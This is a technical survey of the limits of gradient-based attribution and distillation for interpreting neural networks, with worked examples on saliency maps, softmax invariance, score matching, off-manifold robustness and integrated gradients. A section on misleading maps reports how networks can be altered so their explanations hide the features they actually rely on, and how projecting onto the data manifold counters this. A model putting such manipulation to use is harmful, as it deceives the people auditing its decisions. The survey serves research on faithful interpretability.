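# Limits and open problems of gradient-based attribution and distillation for interpreting neural networks

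## What gradient-based attribution and distillation compute

Researchers use gradient-based attribution and distillation to study trained neural networks because reading a network's millions or billions of numerical weights does not show why a given input led to a given output. Attribution gives each input feature or internal component a score meant to express how much it contributed to an output. Distillation trains one model to imitate another, and the imitator may be a second network or something simple enough for a person to read. Both techniques can use the network's gradient, the set of slopes that describe how an output responds to small changes.

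### A network as a function

Here we treat a network as a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), the input features, and returns other numbers. In an image, the features are pixel values. In text, they are the entries of the vectors that represent tokens, which are words or word fragments.

A classifier returns one raw score per class, and this score is the logit. A language model works the same way, with one logit for every token that could come next. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

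pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

Attribution methods usually explain a logit rather than a probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave one reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated images to maximise a class's score. A probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. A second reason is that the slope of a probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which shrinks as the network becomes confident. It falls from about 0.22 when p is 0.67 to about 0.001 when p is 0.999. At high confidence, an attribution computed from the probability would be close to zero everywhere, however strongly the features support the class.

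### Gradient, Jacobian and the straight-line approximation

The gradient of an output f is the vector of its slopes, one for each input feature. The slope for feature i, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the change in f per unit change in xᵢ when the change is very small and the other features stay fixed. A network with several outputs has a gradient for each, and the matrix of all these slopes is the Jacobian.

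The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) works through an example with two features:

y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂)

At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5 (in radians), the output y is 11.652 and the gradient is (5.5, 1.716), so near this point y is about three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂.

The first-order Taylor approximation extends these slopes in a straight line. For a change Δ in the input,

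f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ) Δᵢ

Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 should therefore raise y by 0.55, to 12.202, and the true value is 12.201. The approximation is much less accurate over a long step. Lowering x₂ from 5 to 0 should bring y down to 3.07, but the true value is 0.69. The error comes from curvature, the rate at which the slope changes.

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If ReLUs are a network's only nonlinear parts, the function it computes is made of linear pieces. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018) point out in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* that the Taylor approximation is then exact within a small enough neighbourhood of the input. It stops being exact at the border of the linear piece, where the slopes change abruptly, and the gradient does not show how far away that border is.

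### Why gradients are cheap

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the slopes used in training, also computes the slopes with respect to the input. In the example above, the program first runs the function forwards and stores the values of the logarithm, the product and the sine. It then starts at the output with a slope of 1 and works backwards, applying the chain rule to one operation at a time. The product contributes 5 (the value of x₂) to the slope for x₁ and 2 (the value of x₁) to the slope for x₂. The logarithm adds 1/2 to the first slope, and the sine subtracts cos 5, about 0.284, from the second, giving totals of 5.5 and 1.716. A single backward pass computes both slopes, and one pass would also be enough for a function with a hundred thousand inputs.

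*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* reports that computing one output's gradient takes less than six times as much computation as running the function, and typically two to three times as much. The main drawback is memory use, since the program has to keep the intermediate values. A method that alters the features one at a time needs a separate run for each. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) noted in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that such methods could take hours for a single image.

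Computing a full Jacobian takes one backward pass per output, so a classifier with a thousand classes needs a thousand passes. Attribution methods mostly avoid this by explaining one chosen logit.

### Turning slopes into attributions

A plain saliency map shows |∂f/∂xᵢ|, the absolute value of the gradient of the class score f, at each pixel xᵢ. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. Around a particular image, a deep network's score can be approximated by a first-order Taylor expansion, which is also linear in the pixels and has the partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ as its weights. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest value across the channels at each pixel. A small change to a bright pixel would change the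 score a lot. The map does not show whether the pixel counts for or against the class, because the absolute value discards the sign.

Gradient times input keeps the sign of each slope and multiplies the slope by the feature's value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) explained this product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the input were set to zero. In the two-feature example, the scores are 11.0 for x₁ and 8.58 for x₂. Setting x₂ to zero lowers the output by 10.96, so its score is about 22% too small. The formula gives x₁ a score even though the change it estimates is undefined, because zero has no logarithm.

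Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe gradient times input as an expansion around the origin. This is slightly misleading, because the method computes the gradient at the actual input x and extends a straight line from there to zero.

The gradient and gradient times input can rank the same features in opposite orders without either being wrong. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model of capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, gradient times input credits the first with $105,000 of the final capital and the second with only $10,000. The investor could use the slopes to decide where to put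 the next dollar, and the products to see how much of the final capital came from each investment. Readers can't tell which of the two a heat map shows unless its formula is given.

In a linear model like this one, the products are exact. In a deep network they are approximate, and later methods such as integrated gradients are meant to improve on them by averaging the slope along a path from a reference input. The same calculation works inside a network, with a hidden neuron's activation in place of an input value. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for interpreting networks' internals, warns that such explanations are only as valid as the local linear approximation and cannot directly provide causal explanations.

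### Distillation

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another that is already trained, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and credited an earlier version to Rich Caruana and his collaborators. They wanted a small student to do much of the work of a large network, or an average of several, which takes too much computation to run for many users. They proposed thinking of a network's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs rather than its particular weights. On that view, the student can have a quite different architecture from the teacher.

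The student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities, its "soft targets", which carry more information than the correct label alone. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a classifier that sees a picture of a BMW assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". These small probabilities show how the teacher generalises, but they are often too close to zero to affect training. Distillation therefore raises them by dividing every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. At T = 4, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25, compared with 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1. The student trains at the same raised temperature as the teacher and afterwards runs at T = 1. When T is very high and each example's logits average zero, distillation amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two models'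 logits, the method Caruana's group had used earlier.

Researchers who study neural networks use distillation to produce either a second network that behaves like the first or a simpler copy that people can inspect, such as a decision tree or a list of rules. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of explanation methods for natural-language processing, observes that a tree is easy to follow because every node is a decision rule. Transcoders, sparse models that reproduce what certain layers of a network compute, apply the same idea to parts of a network.

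Researchers usually evaluate a simpler copy by how often its decisions match the original's, which doesn't show whether it computes them the same way. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with sorting algorithms, since many different procedures turn the same list into the same sorted list. Similarly, a tree could match a network's decisions on every input and still misrepresent the steps the network uses to reach them.

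### What the two techniques share

The first-order Taylor approximation connects attribution with distillation. Around an input x, the output f(x) and the gradient define a linear model. Its coefficients are an attribution, and the model is also a simple distilled copy of the network that is accurate near x but may be badly wrong further away.

Jacobian matching trains a student network to match the teacher's slopes as well as its outputs. The slopes matter because a student can match the teacher's outputs at a limited number of points and still behave differently between them. For example, if the teacher computes f(x) = x and the student computes x + sin(2πx), their outputs agree at every whole number, but at those points the teacher's slope is 1 and the student's is about 7.3. Srinivas and Fleuret give a similar illustration, in which several students fit the teacher's data points and the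 slopes at those points help to identify the one closest to the teacher. The teacher and student can have different architectures because the size of the Jacobian depends only on the number of inputs and outputs.

In the doctoral thesis *Gradient-based Methods for Deep Model Interpretability*, Srinivas (2021) used gradients for both distillation and attribution, treating them as a description of a model's local behaviour that does not depend on its architecture. Srinivas first used them to train students from small datasets, then to build a new kind of saliency map. In the last part of the thesis, Srinivas asks why input gradients are informative at all, given that their structure "may as well be arbitrary". This question matters for both distillation and attribution because they rely on local slopes describing the function well.

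### Faithfulness, plausibility and robustness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. But there is no agreed formal account of a network's "reasoning process" to compare an explanation with. A more usable definition, based on interventions, is that an attribution or a simpler copy of the network is faithful to the extent that it agrees with what the network does when someone makes a stated change to its input or parts. A claim of faithfulness has to specify the kind of change, because a correctly computed gradient always predicts the effect of infinitesimal changes correctly but may be quite inaccurate for deleting a word or covering half an image.

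Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the network loses information, so it will always fail on some input. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show how it differs from faithfulness. A printout of all the network's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. An explanation of the network made by asking people which features they would use themselves would have nothing to do with the network, even though it would be perfectly plausible.

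A saliency map can look right without showing which pixels the network depended on. If the network responds to the grass in a photograph of a dog, a map that highlights the dog may look excellent, while a faithful map will look like a mistake. Ancona and colleagues warn that judging maps by eye favours methods that match the viewer's expectations over methods that follow the network more closely. Gradient times input adds to this risk because it multiplies the gradient by the image itself. Even if the gradient were random noise, the product could still show the outlines of bright objects on a dark background.

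An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but no highlight would reflect how the model reached its output. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when, for example, a judge relies on it to assess a prediction of reoffending.

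Attribution robustness is how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly and the output does not. Sarpong and Commey state a strict version called Lipschitz stability, which requires that the distance between two attributions never exceed some fixed number L times the distance between the two inputs. The gradient of a ReLU network generally fails this condition because its slopes jump at the borders between linear pieces, even though the output is continuous. A robust attribution is not necessarily faithful, since a method that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly robust but explain nothing. Where a network's slopes change abruptly, an accurate report of them must change abruptly too.

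## Networks with the same outputs can have different gradients

A student network can match its teacher's outputs without matching its gradients. Ordinary training doesn't directly constrain gradients either, so two networks that give the same outputs can have different gradients and therefore different attributions. Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, calls this gradient multiplicity and traces many reports of unreliable attributions to it.

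### Adding the same function to every logit

Because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, adding one function g(x) to all of a classifier's logits z₁(x), …, z_C(x) leaves the probability pᵢ of every class unchanged:

exp(zᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + g) = exp(g) exp(zᵢ) / (exp(g) Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = pᵢ

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit zᵢ(x) leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(g(x)) cancels. But it changes the gradient of each logit from ∇zᵢ to ∇zᵢ + ∇g. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude that a single logit and its gradient are "meaningless on their own".

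Suppose a classifier with inputs x₁ and x₂ has logits 3x₁ for class 1 and 0 for class 2. The probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−3x₁)), which does not depend on x₂, and the gradient of the class-1 logit is (3, 0). Adding g = 5x₂ to both logits changes them to 3x₁ + 5x₂ and 5x₂. The probabilities stay the same, but the class-1 gradient becomes (3, 5), so a saliency map would rank x₂ above x₁. Adding g = −3x₁ instead would make the gradient (0, 0), and the map would give x₁ a score of zero even though it is the only input that affects the probabilities.

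Training on the probabilities cannot remove g. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows that the gradient of the loss with respect to g is exactly zero, so the original and altered networks are at the same minimum of the loss. Lerma and Lucas suggest that such terms could also arise unintentionally. They altered VGG19, a widely used image classifier, and applied Grad-CAM, which turns gradients at a late layer into a coarse heat map. Maps computed from the altered network's logits highlighted the top left corner whether the target was a football, a maze or a dog, while maps computed from its probabilities matched those of the original network.

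An obvious reply is to differentiate something in which g cancels. The difference between the two logits above is 3x₁ with or without g, and its gradient is (3, 0). The logarithm of a class probability also works, because

∇ log pᵢ = ∇zᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇zⱼ

and ∇g appears once in each term on the right. In the example this gives (3(1 − p₁), 0), which fades at high confidence just as the slope of the probability does, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise can then dominate the gradient. A logit difference does not have this drawback, but someone has to choose the class to compare with, and the map depends on the choice.

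### Small changes in output, large changes in slope

These replies cover only changes that all the logits share. Suppose we add 0.01 sin(10000x₁) to the class-1 logit alone. The logit changes by at most 0.01 and the class probability by at most 0.0025. But the slope of the added term is 100 cos(10000x₁), so the logit's slope with respect to x₁, which was 3 everywhere, now varies between −97 and 103. The added term also remains in the logit difference. Reducing the term's amplitude and raising its frequency enough can bring the two networks' outputs arbitrarily close while their gradients move further apart.

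A trained network is unlikely to contain such a regular wave, and averaging the slope over a wider interval would remove the wave's effect. Still, the example shows that similar outputs do not guarantee similar slopes. The same problem arises in *DiffRatio* (2025), a paper on training image generators. Its method needs the input gradient of a classifier that estimates the ratio between two probability densities. Accurate values alone are not enough for accurate gradients, but the paper proves that the estimated gradients approach the correct ones if the estimated values do and the gradients also satisfy a regularity condition, which limits how sharply they can vary.

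### Logits as an implicit density model

Saliency maps of ordinary image classifiers nevertheless often highlight the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation begins with a different reading of the logits. Formally, one can define a joint probability density over inputs and classes by

p(x, y = i) = exp(zᵢ(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total equal 1. Dividing by the sum over classes gives back the softmax. A classifier therefore contains an implicit model of which inputs are likely, even though nobody trained it to have one. Taking logarithms separates the two parts:

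zᵢ(x) = log p(y = i | x) + log p(x) + log Z

The gradient of a logit is the gradient of the log-probability of the class plus the gradient of log p(x). Classification training constrains only the class probabilities, and adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes only p(x).

If all classes are equally common, the logit gradient is also the gradient of log p(x | y = i), which statisticians call the score of that density. It points towards inputs that are more typical of the class. For a class whose members follow a bell curve with centre μ and variance 1, the score at x is μ − x, which points towards the centre. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that gradients look meaningful when the implicit density resembles the true distribution of images in each class.

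They tested this with score matching, which Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2005 for fitting a density without computing Z. The aim is to minimise the average squared distance between the model's score and the score of the data:

J = ½ E‖∇ log p_model(x) − ∇ log p_data(x)‖²

Nobody knows the data's score, but integration by parts turns the objective into one that doesn't need it:

J = E[tr(∇² log p_model(x)) + ½‖∇ log p_model(x)‖²] + constant

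Here tr(∇² log p_model) is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of log p_model with respect to each feature. Minimising J favours small slopes and strongly negative second derivatives at the data points, so the density tends to peak there. For a Gaussian with the same mean as the data and an adjustable variance s², J is −1/s² + v/(2s⁴) plus a constant, where v is the variance of the data. This is smallest when s² = v, so minimising J recovers the data's variance.

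Computing the trace exactly would take too much compute for a large network, so Srinivas and Fleuret estimated it from how much the logit changed when they added small random noise to the image. They also had to penalise very large traces, because otherwise the implicit density collapsed into spikes on the training images.

The main experiment used an 18-layer ResNet, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Srinivas and Fleuret compared ordinary training with three alternatives: score matching, a penalty on the length of the gradient, and "anti-score-matching", which pushes the trace upwards to make the implicit density worse. To judge the densities, they started from random inputs, followed each network's gradient uphill for a chosen class, and checked whether an independently trained classifier recognised that class in the result.

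| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient-length penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The quality of the attributions followed a similar pattern. When Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients, accuracy held up best in the networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty and worst in the anti-score-matched network. Robust networks might lose less accuracy whichever pixels are replaced, so they also used each of the four networks' gradients to choose which pixels to replace in images shown to the ordinary network. The ordinary network kept more of its accuracy when the pixels were chosen using the score-matched network's gradients than when they were chosen using its own.

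This is good evidence that changing the implicit density changes the maps, but it raises doubts about what the maps explain. If one network's gradients predict a second network's behaviour better than the second network's own gradients do, the first network's gradients may mostly reflect where the informative parts of images usually are, rather than how a particular network uses them. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret a classifier. If there is no alternative, they recommend using networks trained with one of the two penalties.

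The density account also works less well for ordinary networks than for specially trained ones. The ordinary ResNet assigned higher density to noisy images than to real ones, so its implicit density was a poor model of the data. The gradient penalty, which corresponds to only one of the two terms in the score-matching objective, produced more recognisable images than the full objective. Srinivas and Fleuret did not explain why. Other settings of score matching did better, with one reaching 75.37% accuracy and 85.64% recognition, but the results were erratic. At one strength of score matching, changing only the penalty on large traces moved recognition between 41% and 79%.

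More recent work supports the broader idea that classifiers retain information about the distribution of their training data. In *Discriminative Score Function*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated images from random noise using unmodified classifiers, object detectors and image encoders, without a class label or text prompt. This support is indirect because their method uses gradients of a loss with respect to the network's weights. The weights could contain a lot of information about natural images even if the network's logit gradients revealed little of it.

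### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer a later explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, based on where the data lie. Almost any random array of pixels looks like static. Natural images occupy a lower-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all arrays. Training examples vary along this surface, so they constrain the slopes of the network's output along it but give no information about how the output should change when an input leaves it.

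If a dataset has two features and x₂ is always twice x₁, the functions 4x₁, 2x₂ and 6x₁ − x₂ agree on every possible data point, but their gradients are (4, 0), (0, 2) and (6, −1). The first gradient attributes the output only to x₁, the second attributes it only to x₂, and the third gives x₂ a negative attribution. The functions differ only on inputs off the line x₂ = 2x₁. Projecting any of the three gradients onto that line gives the same vector, (0.8, 1.6).

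Srinivas and colleagues call a network off-manifold robust if noise perpendicular to the manifold changes its output less than noise along it. They prove that, for very small noise, this is equivalent to the gradient lying mostly along the manifold. Random noise u with variance σ² in each direction changes the output by about ∇f · u, and the average square of this change is σ²‖∇f‖². If the noise is restricted to perpendicular directions, the average is σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient perpendicular to the manifold. Dividing the second average by the first gives the perpendicular part's share of the gradient's squared length, which is 80% for 4x₁, 20% for 2x₂ and 91% for 6x₁ − x₂.

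Robust training could reduce this share even if it treats all directions alike. A penalty on the gradient's length shrinks the parts along and off the manifold together. The classification loss counteracts the shrinking along the manifold, because telling the classes apart requires slopes there, but it doesn't counteract the shrinking off the manifold. In the two-feature example, the shortest gradient that fits the data is (0.8, 1.6), which lies entirely along the line. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous version of this argument for deep networks.

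They also prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier, which returns the true class probabilities, involve only the parts of the input that carry information about the class. If the backgrounds in pictures of cats and dogs are independent of the animal, this classifier's gradient is zero on the background. In a dataset with many varied classes, the background often helps to identify the class, so even this classifier's gradient would spread over most of the image.

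Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, using several robustness methods at many strengths. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. With little or no robustness training, the networks were more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it. Stronger training reduced off-manifold sensitivity, while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, both sensitivities fell and accuracy dropped steeply. At intermediate strengths, the networks' gradients looked most like the scores computed by a diffusion model, a kind of image generator.

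Off-manifold robustness fits the earlier CIFAR-100 results better than the density account does, since a gradient penalty can remove off-manifold slopes without modelling the density. But the 2023 experiments do not cleanly separate the two explanations. They measured gradient quality by similarity to the diffusion model's estimate of ∇ log p(x | y), which good gradients should also resemble according to the density account.

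Neither account shows that the gradients of ordinary networks are reliable. Srinivas's essay says that they "do not carry much structure naturally", whereas the 2020 paper took their structure as given and tried to explain it. These gradients do carry some structure. When Srinivas and colleagues added a letter "A" to images of handwritten digits, even the ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the irrelevant letter than to noise on the digit, though the difference was much larger in a robust network.

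### Networks altered to give misleading maps

Training does not fully determine a network's gradients, so someone can also manipulate them to deceive. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) showed experimentally that a network can be altered to make its attribution maps misleading while barely changing its accuracy. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) then proved that for any classifier there is another that agrees with it on the whole data manifold and has almost any chosen gradient map. If the manifold has d dimensions and the input has D, the mean squared error between the chosen map and the second classifier's actual map is at most d/D, after suitable scaling. This bound is small when the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the input.

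Anders and colleagues altered image classifiers so that their attribution maps closely resembled an unrelated target, while accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. The effect carried over to images outside the training set and to several gradient-based methods at once. The maps still correctly showed the altered networks' gradients, but they were misleading because most of those gradients described inputs that never occur. A bank that published such maps could appear to base its loan decisions on applicants' finances while relying on their gender.

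Projecting the maps onto the data manifold removed most of the deception, as it does in the two-feature example, and reduced noise. Estimating the manifold is the difficult part. It took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, and Anders and colleagues expected it to be harder for larger images.

Accurate models can also have different explanations without any tampering. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares models on 24 tabular datasets using SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. In 35.4% of the pairs that made identical predictions, the feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Most of the disagreement was between different types of model, such as decision trees and linear models. The figure does not directly measure how much gradients differ, because SHAP values are not gradients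 and models that predict the same label can still assign it different probabilities. But it does show that choosing a different, equally accurate model may change the explanation.

### The same freedom inside the network

Srinivas argues that internal features have the same problem. Suppose two hidden units have activations h₁ and h₂ and the next layer computes 2h₁. Another network could hold u = h₁ + h₂ and v = h₁ − h₂ and compute u + v, which also equals 2h₁. The slopes with respect to h₁ and h₂ are 2 and 0, while those with respect to u and v are 1 and 1, so the attribution goes entirely to one unit in the first network but is split equally between two in the second. The same can happen with any invertible transformation of the units, as long as the next layer undoes it.

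Two common reasons to expect less arbitrariness in practice are that ReLUs act on each unit separately, which may encourage features to line up with individual units, and that many researchers think networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Srinivas regards both as accidental structure that training does not guarantee, but this may be too pessimistic about the last layer. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) studies models whose logit for each label is the dot product of a final hidden vector and a vector for that label, a family that includes most language models. If two such models give identical probabilities on every input, their final hidden vectors are the same up to an invertible linear transformation, provided the vectors span the whole space.

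The guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly identical, as they are in practice. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models that always give the same top label but rank the unlikely labels differently. As the models become more confident, the probabilities of those labels shrink towards zero. The KL divergence, which measures the mismatch between the models' probabilities and is what standard distillation minimises, shrinks too, but the hidden vectors remain as different as before. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar mechanism in real classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. In tests on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations.

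In a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) suggest that a different training objective can help. They subtract the average logit from every logit, which removes any shared function g, and measure the distance between two models' remaining values. They prove that a small distance guarantees similar final representations. KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee. For example, if the smallest probability either model assigns is 0.001, the bound on the squared logit distance is about 190,000 times the KL divergence. In distillation experiments on synthetic data and images, students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved its representations better than students trained on KL divergence. On one image dataset, the logit-trained student also kept concepts that a simple linear classifier could read from the teacher, while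 the KL-trained student largely lost them. These results concern only the final representation, not earlier layers.

### Regularising training

Srinivas proposes building interpretable structure into networks during training, perhaps through smoothness penalties or architectural constraints, instead of hoping that it appears. He leaves open which constraints would work. For attributions, the approach has some support besides the robustness experiments. Srinivas reports that, in work with Bhalla and Lakkaraju, adapting trained models to withstand the input changes used by attribution methods produced attributions that recovered the features known to matter.

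Much of the recent work on internal features uses sparsity, which limits how many components are active or connected at once. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to make a trained language model's attention sparse while preserving its original loss. The behaviours studied then involved fewer components. It remained an open question whether sparsity from the start of training would give simpler or different circuits.

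In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) imposed sparsity from the start in a five-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. Its neurons scored 43% higher on an automated test of interpretability than those of an ordinary model with the same loss, and a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce an individual prediction. This is encouraging evidence that a constraint can select a more interpretable network from many with similar performance. However, another sparse model with the same outputs might use different neurons.

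*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) addresses uniqueness by fixing in advance the concepts used to explain the model's outputs. The authors' company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model with a layer of labelled concepts just before the output. Each logit is an exact sum of contributions from those concepts plus a remainder. Training included masked tokens throughout, so masking a word to measure its effect does not produce an unfamiliar input. Separate training runs would still yield different weights, but they would share the list of concepts and the method of computing attributions.

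Guide Labs reports that the concept layer added a small overhead that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole network, and the layers that produce the concepts remain largely opaque. The exact sum also does not solve the softmax problem, because adding the same vector to every token's output weights would change each concept's contribution to a logit without changing any probability. Comparing a concept's contributions to two tokens removes that ambiguity, because the added amount cancels.

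## A gradient does not measure what happens when a feature is removed

People who ask which features a network relied on often want to know what the output would be without them. A gradient describes how the output responds to an infinitesimal change in the actual input, but removing a feature usually means a large change, and the slope can vary a lot along the way. Removing a feature also requires choosing a value to represent its absence.

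### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises with a slope of 1 until x reaches 1, then stays at 1, a flattening called saturation. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient and gradient times input both give x a score of 0. Yet setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The gradient is right about small changes, since moving x from 2 to 1.9 has no effect. It does not measure the effect of removal because the output changes only below x = 1.

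Large networks saturate too. In The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, the same researchers describe a 22-layer image classifier that gave the correct label for a photograph of a fireboat a probability of 0.999961. Gradient times input summed to only 0.000046 over all the pixels, and the map highlighted irrelevant pixels below a bridge. As the researchers dimmed the photograph towards black, the probability hardly changed until the image reached about a fifth of its original brightness.

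Much of this flatness comes from the softmax, because the researchers explained a probability rather than a logit. Converting the figures to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), removes the softmax's effect. The log-odds of "fireboat" are about 10.2, while gradient times input for the log-odds adds up to about 1.2. A black image gets a probability close to zero, so its log-odds are negative and the true drop is more than 10. The gradient therefore still underestimates the drop, but by a factor of about ten rather than twenty thousand.

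Madsen and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not keep a network close to linear over the input changes people care about, and that users may be unable to tell whether it is. Users could check by running the network on the changed input, but then they would no longer need the gradient's estimate.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the slope over the whole distance between the input x and a baseline x′, the reference input that stands for absence. Let α run from 0 to 1 and follow the output along the straight line between the two:

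h(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′))

The total change in output is the integral of the slope of h:

f(x) − f(x′) = ∫₀¹ h′(α) dα

By the chain rule, h′(α) is the sum over features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ, with each slope taken at the current point on the line. Collecting the terms for feature i gives its attribution:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The kinks in a ReLU network normally don't affect this sum, because the line crosses them at isolated points.

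For the function above, take x = 2 and a baseline of 0. The point on the line is 2α, so the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. This equals the drop in output when x changes from 2 to 0.

A program approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, although a translation system needed up to 1,000. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input. This check catches numerical errors, but it can't detect a badly chosen baseline, because an accurate sum will match the change in output for any baseline.

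The method has helped find real faults. In a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms received identical attributions despite having different neighbours. They traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms and atom pairs. In a model that classifies questions by the type of answer they need, the attributions showed that the name "charles" counted as evidence that a question needed a yes/no answer.

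Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, so an individual attribution need not equal the effect of removing that feature. Take f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line between them, x₁ is the smaller value, so integrated gradients assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. But setting either feature alone to 0 lowers the output by 1, and so does setting both to 0. The separate removal effects add up to 2, while a complete attribution must sum to 1, so it cannot match both effects. The same conflict arises whenever the features' separate removal effects don't add up to their joint effect.

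### The choice of baseline

With a baseline of 1 instead of 0, the attribution of x = 2 in the one-ReLU example falls from 1 to 0, because the function is flat between 1 and 2. Both attributions satisfy completeness, because f(2) − f(0) = 1 and f(2) − f(1) = 0. Which one is useful depends on what x represents. A baseline of 0 naturally represents absence if x is a number of unpaid bills, but it makes no sense for a body temperature, where a typical value would be a better choice.

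Attributions depend on the baseline even for a linear model. In the earlier investment example, the attributions of $105,000 and $10,000 are relative to a baseline of no money in either investment. If the baseline is instead the same $100,000 in the first investment and nothing in the second, the attributions become $0 and $10,000.

Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, place gradient times input and integrated gradients in one family, with the formula

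aᵢ = E[∂f/∂xᵢ] · (xᵢ − bᵢ)

where b is the baseline and E is an average. Members of the family differ in the baseline and in the points over which they average the gradient. Gradient times input uses a baseline of zero but takes the gradient only at the input. Expected gradients, another member, also averages over many baselines.

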